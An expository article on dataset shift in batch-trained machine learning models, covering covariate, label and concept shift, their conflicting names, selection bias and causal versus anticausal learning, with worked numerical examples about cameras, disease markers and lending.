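# Dataset shift and concept shift in batch learning

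## What a trained model assumes about the data it will meet

Supervised learning fits a rule to examples with known outcomes, then uses it to predict outcomes that are not yet known. Each example pairs an input x (a photograph, a loan application, a set of sensor readings) with an outcome y, also called a label (what the photograph shows, whether the borrower repaid). In batch learning, which *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) calls offline learning, the developer collects the whole training set, fits the model once and then uses it unchanged. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) points out that this assumes the process generating the data stays constant through training, testing and deployment. Dataset shift occurs when that process changes.

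Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues collected early work on the problem in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). Amos Storkey begins the opening chapter with the example of a camera company that has developed pattern recognition software for its own cameras and now wants to sell it for use on other makers' cameras. He asks whether the company needs to worry about the differences between the cameras.

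Storkey does not specify the software's task, so suppose it sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor shots using only one feature, whether the picture has a warm, orange cast. Household bulbs tend to produce this cast, and daylight mostly does not. Real software would use thousands of features, but with one we can do the arithmetic by hand.

### The joint distribution and its two factorisations

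The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the probability of every combination of input and outcome. Say that on the company's own camera, Camera A, 36% of photographs are warm and indoor, 4% warm and outdoor, 6% neutral and indoor, and 54% neutral and outdoor. Those four numbers are the whole distribution, and there are two ways to take them apart:

P(x,y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

The left-hand product starts from the inputs. Of all photographs, 40% are warm, and indoor shots make up 90% of the warm photographs and 10% of the neutral ones. The right-hand product starts from the outcomes. Of all photographs, 42% are indoor shots, and about 86% of the indoor shots are warm, compared with 7% of the outdoor ones.

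The choice of factorization makes no difference algebraically, but it matters when the world changes, because a change usually affects one factor and leaves the other alone. Which factor it affects depends on what causes what. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) sorts prediction problems by causal direction. In credit card fraud, the user's behaviour (the input) determines whether there is fraud (the outcome), so P(y|x)P(x) follows the causal order. In medical diagnosis, the disease (the outcome) causes the symptoms (the input), so P(x|y)P(y) follows the causal order. The camera problem resembles diagnosis because the room causes the orange cast.

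Most predictive models learn only P(y|x). Storkey warns that such a model's success in a static environment is no evidence that the learned P(y|x) will still hold if the underlying causes change. The model can do very well in that environment even when y causes x, because the factorisations P(y|x)P(x) and P(x|y)P(y) describe the same data equally well.

### Error, the best possible rule and regret

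A loss function puts a price on each mistake. The usual one for classification, zero-one loss, charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error of a rule h is its average loss over the joint distribution:

ε_P(h) = Σ P(x,y) · L(y, h(x)), summed over all pairs (x,y)

With zero-one loss, this is the probability of a wrong answer. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, the best prediction for a given x depends on the distribution of y given that x. With two outcomes, the best rule picks whichever has a probability above one half. For Camera A, it predicts "indoor" for warm pictures and "outdoor" for neutral ones. The rule is wrong on the 4% of photographs that are warm and outdoor and the 6% that are neutral and indoor, so its error is 10%. No rule that uses only the colour cast has a lower error.

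The company sells the software to two other camera makers. Camera B partly corrects for indoor lighting. Camera C corrects for it so thoroughly that most of its remaining warm photographs are of sunsets. To simplify the comparison, suppose that on all three cameras 40% of photographs are warm and 42% are taken indoors.

| Camera | Indoor share of warm photos | Indoor share of neutral photos | Error of the Camera A rule | Lowest possible error | Regret |
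|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| B | 60% | 30% | 34% | 34% | 0 |
| C | 15% | 60% | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

Regret is a model's error in the new setting minus the lowest error that any allowed model could reach there. In practice, the allowed models are the family a developer searches, such as linear rules or neural networks of a given size, and the best of them may have a higher error than the best conceivable rule. Here, all four possible rules are allowed.

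On Camera B the software makes more than three times as many mistakes as before, but its regret is zero because the old rule is still the best use of the colour cast, which has become a weaker clue. Retraining on more photographs would not help unless the software also used something other than colour. On Camera C the clue has reversed, so the model has learned the wrong rule for its new job, and swapping its two answers would cut the error from 70% to 30%. A rise in error alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

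### What a held-out test score measures

Developers estimate a model's error by testing it on data they set aside from training. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split into training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. It works because each held-out example is a fresh draw from P. The average loss over n such examples has expected value ε_P(h) and standard deviation √(ε(1−ε)/n). With 10,000 held-out photographs from Camera A and a true error of 10%, the standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points, so the company can be quite sure of its 10% estimate.

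That calculation doesn't take into account which camera the customer owns. Write P for the source distribution, which produced the training and test data, and Q for the target distribution, which the model meets in use. The error that matters is ε_Q(h), but the held-out average converges to ε_P(h) as the test set grows. Another million test pictures from Camera A would narrow the interval around 10%, but the software would still be wrong 70% of the time on Camera C.

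For any loss between 0 and 1, the two errors differ by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is half the sum of |P(x,y) − Q(x,y)| over all pairs. Between Camera A and Camera C the distance is 0.60 and the error rises by exactly 60 points; between A and B the distance is 0.24 and the error rises by exactly 24 points, so both examples reach the bound. The bound is less useful with realistic data. Webb, Lee and colleagues use the same distance to measure change in *Analyzing concept drift and shift from sample data*, and they prove that it never decreases as attributes are added. With many attributes, small differences add up until the distance is close to its maximum of 1, where the bound rules out almost nothing.

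A test score can also mislead when P and Q are identical, if developers keep consulting it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives an example in which k rules guess at random, and those that happen to score better than chance on the n available examples are combined by majority vote. The vote beats chance on those examples by a margin proportional to √(k/n), but does no better than chance on new data. A fresh sample from P would expose this failure, which comes from reusing the test set, but it would not expose dataset shift.

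### Where the name comes from

Formally, dataset shift is present whenever

P(x,y) ≠ Q(x,y)

Moreno-Torres and colleagues recommended this definition in 2012, with "training" and "test" in place of source and target. They credit the term to the 2009 volume, which grew out of "Learning When Test and Training Inputs Have Different Distributions", a workshop its editors organised at the 2006 Neural Information Processing Systems conference. Before that, researchers had called the same thing "changing environments", "fracture points" and "changes of classification", among other names, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues complained that this variety made the literature hard to search. Their closing summary also uses "dataset shift" in a narrower sense, for cases that fit none of the named types, but the broad definition became the usual one.

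The workshop's title mentions only inputs, and the book has the same emphasis. Its whole section on algorithms deals with covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues had to add concept shift from other sources.

### Concept shift and concept drift

"Concept drift" is the more common phrase, and it comes from research on data streams, where examples arrive one after another and their distribution may change. Webb and colleagues use "concept drift" for change over time in the distribution a model learns from, and "concept shift" for cases where someone applies a model learned from one distribution to data from another. For example, a model built on a firm's customers may be used to score people who are not yet customers.

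They use "concept" for the entire joint distribution, which makes their concept shift the same thing as dataset shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, and this sense is more useful. But P(y|x) can change just because the class proportions do. Suppose that Camera A's owners spend the winter at home and the indoor share of their photographs rises from 42% to 70%. The camera records indoor and outdoor scenes just as before, but the probability that a warm picture is an indoor shot rises from 90% to about 97%, and for a neutral picture it rises from 10% to about 26%. This is known as label shift. Concept shift is a change in the relation that new class proportions alone do not explain, like the move from Camera A to Camera C.

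Research on data streams mostly assumes that the true labels eventually arrive. Gama and colleagues describe a loop in which the model makes a prediction, the system computes the loss when the true label arrives, and it then uses the new example to update the model. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) includes a label delay τ, so at time t the operator can compute accuracy only up to time t − τ. Once the labels arrive, a reversed rule shows up as a run of mistakes.

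A batch model gets no feedback on its predictions unless somebody builds a way to collect it. Users don't tell a camera company when its model mistakes an indoor picture for an outdoor one. Lenders get some feedback, because they eventually learn whether a borrower defaulted, but only for the applicants they approved.

A deployed model receives inputs automatically, but monitoring them is a poor substitute for having labels. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that changes in the input distribution are detectable without labels. Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that detectors that work without labels can find changes in P(x) but not in P(y|x). All three cameras produce 40% warm pictures, so a monitor tracking that share would raise no alarm. Monitoring inputs can also raise an alarm when performance has not clearly dropped. In *When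 to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) found strong evidence of change in 190 of 428 features between the earlier and later halves of a set of 590,000 card transactions, yet the drop in model performance was absent or inconsistent.

Dasari's main experiment compared several schedules for retraining a simple linear classifier while the relation between inputs and outcome changed, across 3,933 runs on synthetic, network-intrusion and loan data. When the classifier also updated itself after every labelled example, no schedule differed from never retraining by a practically significant margin in any of 54 comparisons. When it stayed frozen between retrainings, which Dasari describes as a common way of running batch-trained models, accuracy after the change differed by 15 to 55 percentage points depending on the schedule. Labels arrived immediately in these runs and much of the drift was artificial, so the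 figures should not be taken as typical of losses in practice. The contrast is still large, and batch models usually lack the steady supply of labels that the self-updating classifier relied on.

### Many source labels, few target labels

The company in Storkey's example has many labelled photographs from Camera A and can get unlabelled ones from Camera C cheaply, but it would have to pay somebody to label them. Developers are very often in this position. In general, a developer wants a low ε_Q(h) but has n labelled examples from P and only m from Q, where m is much smaller than n and often zero. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, distinguish domain adaptation, where the developer has some data from the target, from domain generalization, where the developer has none. Both belong to the wider field of transfer learning, which uses data from several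 earlier settings to help with a new one.

How useful the source labels are depends on what P and Q have in common, and one requirement is that their supports overlap. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it. Chen and Xia stress that outside the support of P, the source data are consistent with any value of P(y|x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Such a model may face an acute form of this problem. The source data contain no information about whether the relation between x and y has changed for inputs that never occurred in training.

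Even with complete overlap, some assumption about the nature of the shift is needed. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states that without one, meaningful prediction of the target labels is not feasible. In the three-camera example, a set of unlabelled photographs, 40% of them warm, fits every row of the table equally well, yet the best rule for one row is wrong 70% of the time in another. A few labels help considerably. Among twenty warm photographs from Camera C, about three would be indoor shots, compared with about eighteen from Camera A. Twenty labels are therefore enough to show that the old rule is now usually wrong for warm photographs, but far too few to train a realistic image classifier from scratch.

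## The four standard types of shift

Papers from 2025 still use versions of the classification that Moreno-Torres and colleagues published in 2012. It names a shift by the factor that changes and by the causal direction of the problem. They took the distinction between causal directions from Tom Fawcett and Peter Flach, and they write X→Y for problems in which the inputs cause the outcome and Y→X for the reverse. The definitions are:

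- Covariate shift occurs in X→Y problems when P(x) ≠ Q(x) but P(y|x) = Q(y|x). "Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input.
- Prior probability shift, which recent papers usually call label shift, occurs in Y→X problems when P(y) ≠ Q(y) but P(x|y) = Q(x|y).
- Concept shift occurs in X→Y problems when P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x) but P(x) = Q(x). In Y→X problems it occurs when P(x|y) ≠ Q(x|y) but P(y) = Q(y).
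- In the remaining cases both factors change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues gave these cases no name of their own.

The causal condition explains why one factor can stay the same. If an infection causes a disease, more infections will mean more disease, but the risk to each infected person need not change. However, the share of ill people who had the infection will usually change when the infection becomes more common. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) likewise associates covariate shift with predicting effects and label shift with predicting causes, so it treats diagnosis as a label shift problem.

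Later authors often drop the causal condition and keep only the equations. Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2023), in *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift*, write A for the population an example came from and restate the types as independence conditions. Under covariate shift, y is independent of A given x, so once x is known, the population adds no information about y. Under label shift, x is independent of A given y. Under one form of concept shift, x is independent of A, and under the other, y is independent of A. All four conditions also hold when nothing has changed, so each one is an assumption about which part of the source data a developer can safely reuse.

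### One example through every type

In this example, a marker x and a disease y are each present (1) or absent (0). In the source population, P(y=1) = 0.2, P(x=1|y=1) = 0.9 and P(x=1|y=0) = 0.1. Out of 1,000 people, 180 are ill and have the marker, 20 are ill without it, 80 are healthy with it and 720 are healthy without it. The marker is present in 26% of people, and 69% of them are ill, compared with 2.7% of the rest. The best rule is y = x, which classifies everyone with the marker as ill and everyone else as healthy. It misclassifies 100 of the 1,000 people, an error rate of 10%.

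These numbers fit either causal direction. The marker could be a past infection that causes the disease, or a protein that the disease releases into the blood.

**Covariate shift.** Suppose the marker is the infection, and it spreads until 60% of people have had it, while the risk of illness within the infected and uninfected groups does not change. The rule is now wrong about 185 infected people who are healthy and 11 uninfected people who are ill, so its error rises to 19.5%. But 69% of infected people are still ill, so "ill" is still the best answer for them. No other rule that uses only the marker does better, so regret is zero. The problem has become harder because more people now belong to the group in which the marker predicts illness less reliably.

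Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example of covariate shift in which the best decision boundary moves, which cannot happen under their own definition. They place the inputs of two classes around −1.5 and 1.5, then move the upper cluster to 0.5. If the upper class moves with its cluster, an input of −0.25 was more likely to belong to the lower class before the move and is more likely to belong to the upper class after it, so P(y|x) has changed. If P(y|x) stays the same, so does the best answer at every x. Covariate shift can still change the best rule within a restricted family, such as straight lines, which is one reason reweighting the training data can help.

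**Label shift.** Now let the marker be the protein, and suppose a screening programme adopts a clinic's rule in a population where only 2% of people have the disease. Out of 1,000 people, 20 are ill, and 18 of them have the protein. Of the 980 healthy people, 98 have it. The rule is wrong about 2 ill people and 98 healthy people, so its error is still 10%. It would be 10% at any disease rate, because the rule is wrong about one in ten of the ill and one in ten of the healthy. Yet only 16% of people with the protein are now ill, and always answering "healthy" would give an error of only 2%.

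A test that never finds a case is useless to a doctor. It does best under zero-one loss only because that loss gives a missed case and a false alarm equal weight. In the screening programme, y = x finds 18 cases and raises 98 false alarms, so it becomes the better rule again if a missed case counts more than about 5.4 times as much as a false alarm. Before the shift, it was the better rule even if a missed case counted only half as much as a false alarm. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note this close relation between class proportions and the weights given to errors.

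The causal direction is easy to overlook here. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (Cai and Wei, 2019) uses a very similar situation as an example of covariate shift, in which a disease classifier is trained on clinical studies and then used on the general public. Covariate shift is the right assumption if the inputs are risk factors and the risk at each level is the same in both groups. If the inputs are symptoms, label shift is the more natural assumption, and a developer who assumed covariate shift would see no reason to change the rule.

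**Concept shift.** In the infection example, suppose 26% of people are infected, as at the start. A preventive treatment cuts the share of infected people who fall ill from 69% to 30%, while the risk to uninfected people stays at 2.7%. Cai and Wei mention new treatments and preventive measures as a cause of this kind of change. The rule is now wrong about 182 infected and 20 uninfected people in 1,000, an error of 20.2%. Predicting that everybody stays healthy would be wrong only 9.8% of the time.

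The protein example, with 20% of people ill, can also illustrate the Y→X form. Suppose the laboratory switches to a reagent that also reacts to a harmless substance, and 30% of healthy people now test positive instead of 10%. The rule's error rises to 26%, which is worse than the 20% error from calling everybody healthy. In this form of concept shift, the distribution of the inputs does change, with positive tests rising from 26% to 42%, even though the share of ill people stays the same.

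| Case | Share with the marker | Share ill | Ill among those with the marker | Error of y = x | Lowest possible error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 26% | 20% | 69% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
| Covariate shift | 60% | 42.6% | 69% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 0 |
| Label shift | 11.6% | 2% | 16% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 8.0 points |
| Concept shift, X→Y | 26% | 9.8% | 30% | 20.2% | 9.8% | 10.4 points |
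| Concept shift, Y→X | 42% | 20% | 43% | 26.0% | 20.0% | 6.0 points |
| Both factors change, X→Y | 60% | 19.1% | 30% | 43.1% | 19.1% | 24.0 points |

Covariate shift and the X→Y concept shift produce almost the same error, 19.5% and 20.2%, but they call for opposite responses. Under concept shift, the operator should stop classifying people with the marker as ill, which cuts the error by more than half. The same change under covariate shift would raise the error from 19.5% to 42.6%. Under label shift, the error does not change, even though the old rule is far from the best one.

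### Label shift also changes P(y|x)

In the screening programme, as with Camera A's winter photographs, new class proportions alone change P(y|x). The probability that somebody with a positive test is ill falls from 69% to 16%, and Bayes' theorem gives the reason. Under label shift,

Q(y=1|x) / Q(y=0|x) = [P(x|y=1) / P(x|y=0)] × [Q(y=1) / Q(y=0)]

The first ratio on the right is the strength of the evidence. For a positive test it is 0.9/0.1 = 9 in both places. The second ratio is the odds of disease before the test, which are 1:4 in the clinic and 1:49 in the screening programme. The odds after a positive test therefore fall from 2.25 in the clinic to about 0.18 in the screening programme.

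Label shift changes both P(x) and P(y|x), so it does not fit into a single category when shifts are divided only into changes in X and changes in Y|X. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) and *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) both use this division.

Cai and colleagues also split a change in a model's error into parts due to X and to Y|X. They measure the Y|X part by comparing the model's error in the two settings on one mix of inputs that is common in both. In the screening example, their formula shows that the change in Y|X raises the error by 6.9 percentage points and the change in X lowers it by 6.9 points. The rule does much worse on people with positive tests, 84% of whom are now healthy, but there are fewer such people, and the two effects cancel. Cai and colleagues note that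 one can condition on y instead of x to diagnose label shift. If we do that here with the same data and model, every part is zero, because the rule is still wrong about 10% of the ill and 10% of the healthy.

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, use a similar identity to measure the shift itself. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and for the change from source to target it divides in two ways:

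KL(x,y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x) = KL(y) + KL(x|y)

In the screening example, the total shift is 0.153, using natural logarithms. If the joint distribution is factored as P(y)P(x|y), all of the shift is in the class proportions, P(y). If it is factored as P(x)P(y|x), 0.064 of the shift is in P(x) and 0.089 is in P(y|x), so more than half of this pure label shift appears as a change in the relation between input and outcome.

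A count of "Y|X shifts" may therefore include label shifts as well as concept shifts. The distinction matters in practice because a developer who is confident that P(x|y) has stayed the same can often correct for label shift without target labels.

### When both factors change

The last row of the table combines the spread of the infection with the preventive treatment. The old rule is now wrong 43% of the time, and the best rule 19%. Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote that researchers usually left such cases out because they are rarer than the other types and so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". This must mean impossible without plenty of labelled target data, since a developer who had such data could train a new model.

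They offered no measurements to show that these cases are rare, and later authors disagree. Cai and colleagues state that real shifts combine changes in X and in Y|X. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) also states that features and labels often change together in real data.

Whether a shift counts as impossible also depends on the causal direction, so a developer who picks the wrong factorisation can mistake a manageable shift for an impossible one. The screening example is ordinary label shift when treated as a Y→X problem, but it becomes one of the impossible cases when treated as an X→Y problem, because both P(x) and P(y|x) change. Likewise, the covariate shift in the table changes both P(y) and P(x|y) when treated as a Y→X problem.

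Some shifts that change both factors under either reading still have a simple structure. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* studies those in which

Q(x,y) = P(x,y) · h(x) · g(y)

where h depends only on the input and g only on the outcome. If g is constant this is covariate shift, and if h is constant it is label shift. Any other shift of this form amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse.

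For a marker and a disease, the odds ratio shows whether a combination of covariate shift and label shift could have produced a change. It is the number of ill people with the marker times the number of healthy people without it, divided by the product of the other two groups. In the source population it is (180 × 720) / (20 × 80) = 81. Multiplying by h(x) and g(y) doesn't change it, so it is also 81 in the covariate shift and label shift examples. The preventive treatment lowers it to about 15 and the new reagent lowers it to 21, so no such combination could have produced either change.

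Even with this structure, unlabelled data are not enough to work out the shift. Suppose that only 2% of the population has the disease, but people with the marker come forward for testing more often, so that 26% of those tested have the marker, as in the source. The unlabelled data then look exactly like the source data, but only 16% of people with the marker are ill, compared with 69% in the source. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) makes the general point that unlabelled target data do not fully determine a shift of this kind unless the developer adds assumptions.

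*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* proposes a different restriction, sparse joint shift. The labels and a few of the features may change together, but the distribution of the remaining features, given the labels and those few features, must stay the same. This assumption is plausible when a developer has many features and most of them behave as before. With a single marker it would be useless, because there would be no remaining features for it to constrain.

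### Conflicting names

The confusing terminology that Moreno-Torres and colleagues wanted to fix included the names of the individual types of shift. They collected one definition of covariate shift, from a 2009 paper by David Cieslak and Nitesh Chawla, that required P(y|x) to change, which is the opposite of the usual meaning. Chawla also co-wrote the 2012 paper with Moreno-Torres.

The 2012 paper is itself inconsistent about prior probability shift. Its formal definition holds P(x|y) fixed, but its closing summary describes the shift as a change in P(y) with P(y|x) fixed. If P(y|x) is fixed, the class proportions can change only because P(x) has changed, so the summary describes a covariate shift. The spread of the infection fits the summary's description, since the share of ill people rises from 20% to 42.6% while the risk at each value of the marker stays the same. The screening programme,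 a textbook label shift, does not fit it. Anyone who relied on the summary would conclude that the best rule had not changed in a case where the old rule has a regret of 8 points.

*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025), a study of traffic-light control, makes the same mistake. It defines label shift as a changed P(Y) with an unchanged P(Y|X). Its definition of concept shift requires only that P(Y|X) change, so a true label shift counts as concept shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), about estimating class proportions, gives the standard definitions and calls the difference between covariate shift and prior probability shift "subtle".

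Statisticians who work on transfer learning use different terms. Cai and Wei use "posterior drift" for a changed P(y|x) with the same P(x), which is the X→Y form of concept shift. Their theory assumes that the more likely outcome at each x is the same in both populations. This excludes the preventive treatment, because most infected people are ill without it and healthy with it. Fan, Gao and Klusowski (2023), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Unreliable Source Data*, call a changed P(y|x) "label shift (or posterior shift)" when P(x) is the same or similar. They treat label shift in the standard sense as a special case, but it usually changes P(x) too, so it fits their definition only because they allow P(x) to be similar rather than identical. In the screening programme, for example, the share of people with the marker fell from 26% to 11.6%.

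Authors also disagree about what must stay the same under concept shift. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), about models that track what students have learned, uses "concept drift" for a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes the case in which P(Y) is fixed as well. Requiring a fixed P(Y) excludes the preventive treatment, which changes P(Y) by cutting the share of ill people from 20% to 9.8%.

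*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* groups label shift and concept shift together as "semantic shifts". It defines label shift in the standard way but illustrates it with a new class that was absent from the training data. The definition doesn't cover this example, because P(x|y) is undefined in the training distribution for a class that never occurs there. Reweighting the old examples can't supply the missing class, so the developer would need new data.

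Some alternative names are more informative than the standard ones. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses "prevalence shift" for a change in how common a disease is and "manifestation shift" for a change in how it appears in the body. *FedRC* (2023), on training a shared model across many separate datasets, calls the two forms of concept shift "same feature different labels" and "same label different features". Qiu and colleagues' name for the X→Y form, "concept shift in the features", is easier to misread, because the distribution of the features stays the same.

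| Standard type | What stays the same | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Outcome given input | Population drift, population shift |
| Label shift | Input given outcome | Prior probability shift, target shift, prevalence shift, choice-based sampling |
| Concept shift, X→Y | Distribution of inputs | Concept drift, posterior drift, posterior shift, annotation shift, concept shift in the features |
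| Concept shift, Y→X | Class proportions | Manifestation shift, concept shift in the labels |

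## Other classifications, by cause and by source of the change

The four standard types describe which part of the distribution changed, but not why. Moreno-Torres and colleagues discuss causes such as biased sampling separately, and stress that these can lead to a shift but are not themselves shifts. In his chapter of the 2009 volume, Storkey had instead classified shifts by how the data arose. Besides covariate shift and prior probability shift, he lists sample selection bias, imbalanced data, domain shift and source component shift. The extra categories matter because a developer who knows the cause of a shift can sometimes repair it when, judging by the equations alone, only new labels would help.

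### New instruments and hidden groups

Domain shift is a change in how the world is measured, while the world itself stays the same. Storkey assumes an underlying quantity x0 whose relation to the outcome is the same everywhere. The developer sees only a measurement x = f(x0), and f differs between source and target. The three cameras fit this description if x0 is the light entering the lens and f is the camera's colour processing, and the laboratory's new reagent fits it too. Under the 2012 scheme, both examples are concept shift.

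The camera company could photograph a few hundred scenes with Camera A and Camera C side by side and learn to convert one camera's colours into the other's, without labelling any pictures as indoor or outdoor. But this works only if f preserves the information. Camera C removes the orange cast from most indoor pictures, and a conversion can't restore it if nothing else in the finished picture reveals it. In that case, the company would need the raw sensor data.

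Source component shift is a change in the mix of subpopulations. Suppose that half of the 1,000 people in the disease example carry an unrecorded gene variant. Among the carriers, 170 of the 190 people with the marker are ill, compared with only 10 of the 70 among the non-carriers. In each group, 10 people without the marker are also ill. Together the two groups give the original 180 ill people out of 260 with the marker, or 69%.

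If carriers make up only 10% of the target population, that share falls to 32%, although nothing has changed within either group. The old rule's error rises from 10% to 13.2%, while always answering "healthy" would be wrong only 7.2% of the time. P(x), P(y), P(y|x) and P(x|y) all change, so this is one of the unnamed cases that Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered impossible. Yet if the developer could test people for the variant and add the result as an input, the change would be an ordinary covariate shift.

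### How examples get into the training set

Storkey's other two categories concern the choice of training examples. Let s = 1 for examples that enter the training set and s = 0 for the rest. The source distribution is then a selected part of the target:

P(x,y) = Q(x,y | s=1) = Q(x,y) · Q(s=1 | x,y) / Q(s=1)

The type of shift depends on which variables, if any, affect the selection probability Q(s=1|x,y). In *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, Zadrozny (2004) distinguished four cases, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues linked each to the shifts it can produce.

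Lending provides examples of all four, because a lender learns the outcome only of the loans it approves. Suppose 1,000 people apply. Half have low incomes, and 40% of them would default. The other half have high incomes, and 10% would default. The lender wants a model that works for all applicants.

- It could approve half of the applicants by lottery. The approved loans would then be a fair sample.
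- It could approve 90% of high-income applicants and 20% of low-income ones, choosing by lottery within each group. The approved loans would contain too few low-income borrowers, but the default rate at each income level would be right.
- It could approve everybody, but then keep all 250 defaulters in the training file and only a third of the 750 people who repaid. This is what Storkey means by imbalanced data, a deliberate rebalancing that gives the model more examples of a rare class.
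- It could let loan officers interview the low-income applicants and approve the 100 who seem most reliable. If the officers are good judges, perhaps only 15 of those 100 default.

| Selection depends on | Name | Low-income default rate in training data | High-income default rate in training data | Possible shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Missing completely at random | 40% | 10% | None |
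| x | Missing at random | 40% | 10% | Covariate shift |
| y | Missing at random-class | 67% | 25% | Label shift |
| Both x and y | Missing not at random | 15% | 10% | Any type, or several at once |

The lender can easily correct for the rebalanced file because it knows that it kept one repaid loan in three. Dividing the odds of default by three turns 67% back into 40% and 25% back into 10%. Correcting for the interviews is much harder. A model trained on the approved loans would estimate a low-income applicant's risk at 15%, and the lender would discover the true figure only after lending to people its officers would have turned away. Credit analysts call the general problem reject inference.

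Zadrozny advises recording everything that influenced the selection and using it as an input, even if it has no direct effect on the outcome. If the officers had written down their impressions as scores, the selection would depend only on x. This approach still fails if some applicants had no chance of approval. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this censorship, and it arises when a fixed rule, such as a credit model with a cut-off, makes the decision. The approved loans then contain no evidence about anybody below the cut-off.

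The economist James Heckman found a way to correct for some selection that depends on the outcome. His 1979 method first models who enters the sample, then adds a term calculated from that model to the equation for the outcome. It assumes linear models with normally distributed errors. Critics cited by Moreno-Torres and colleagues say it also often needs good predictors of selection that do not appear in the outcome equation. In the lending example, the strictness of the officer who happened to handle the application could be such a predictor, because it affects approval but not the applicant's ability to repay.

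Even selection on x alone affects some learning methods more than others. Zadrozny tested this on the Adult dataset by making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training sample, then testing on the full range of ages. For logistic regression, which models P(y|x) directly, the gap in error between training on biased and fair samples shrank as the samples grew. For naive Bayes, which assumes that the inputs are independent within each class, error rose as the biased training sample grew. The result for logistic regression depends on its formula fitting the true relation reasonably well.

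Selection can explain only some shifts. If the training set is a selected part of the target, every combination of input and outcome in it must also be possible in the target. This may not be true when a lender moves to another country. Moreno-Torres and colleagues attribute such cases to a second cause, environments that vary over time or between places. This cause can produce any type of shift. It includes adversaries such as spammers, who study a filter and change their messages to get past it.

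### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Storkey's scheme requires the developer to know a lot about the data's history. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, try to infer as much as possible from the causal direction alone. They write the effect as E = φ(C, N), where C is the cause, N is noise and φ is the mechanism that produces E from C and N. Their main assumption is that P(E|C) contains no information about P(C), so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other.

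When the infection spreads in the earlier example, the distribution of the cause changes but the mechanism does not. In the backward direction, from illness to infection, both the marginal and the conditional distribution change. Illness becomes more common, and the share of people who have had the infection rises from 90% to 97% among the ill and from 10% to 32% among the healthy.

Schölkopf and colleagues find the assumption plausible for natural mechanisms. Their example is gene splicing, where the basic machinery may be the same across species whose genomes differ. The assumption is less safe for mechanisms that people run. If a bank receives many more risky applications, it may tighten its terms for everyone, which could change the default rate of each kind of borrower.

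The assumption leads to a prediction about semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones from the same distribution. Unlabelled examples provide information about P(x), which is useless for learning P(y|x) if x causes y. If y causes x, as when a person's intention to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, then P(x) and P(y|x) depend on the same mechanism, and unlabelled images may help, for instance by forming clusters that correspond to the digits.

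Schölkopf and colleagues tested the prediction on results that other researchers had already published:

- On eight benchmark datasets with 100 labelled examples each, semi-supervised methods helped in most of the datasets where the outcome caused at least one input or shared a hidden cause with it. They did not significantly help in the one dataset where the inputs caused the outcome.
- On 26 further classification datasets, a method called self-training did not significantly reduce errors in the three causal datasets, but did help in several of the others.
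- On 31 regression datasets, unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven that they judged anticausal (p = 0.0156). Across the nine that they judged causal, there was usually little improvement (p = 0.6523).

With seven datasets, the lowest p-value their test can give is 0.0156, and it requires all seven to improve. This is encouraging, but the two classification comparisons include only four causal datasets between them. The researchers also sorted the datasets by their own judgement, although they did so before the analysis for the regression data. The source and target distributions were the same throughout, so the results support the independence assumption but don't test whether P(E|C) stays the same under a real shift.

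### When the class proportions and the inputs within each class both change

*Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) extends the anticausal case. It uses "target shift" for label shift and "conditional shift" for a change in P(x|y) with P(y) fixed. In generalised target shift, P(y) and P(x|y) both change, but P(x|y) only in restricted ways.

The restriction makes the problem solvable without target labels. Suppose a protein test gives readings around 10 for healthy people and around 20 for ill people. A second laboratory's unlabelled readings cluster around 15 and 25, with 5% in the upper cluster. If the second laboratory's instrument can differ only by adding a constant to every reading, that constant must be 5, so the 5% of people in the upper cluster are ill. If any change is allowed, the upper cluster could equally be the healthy people.

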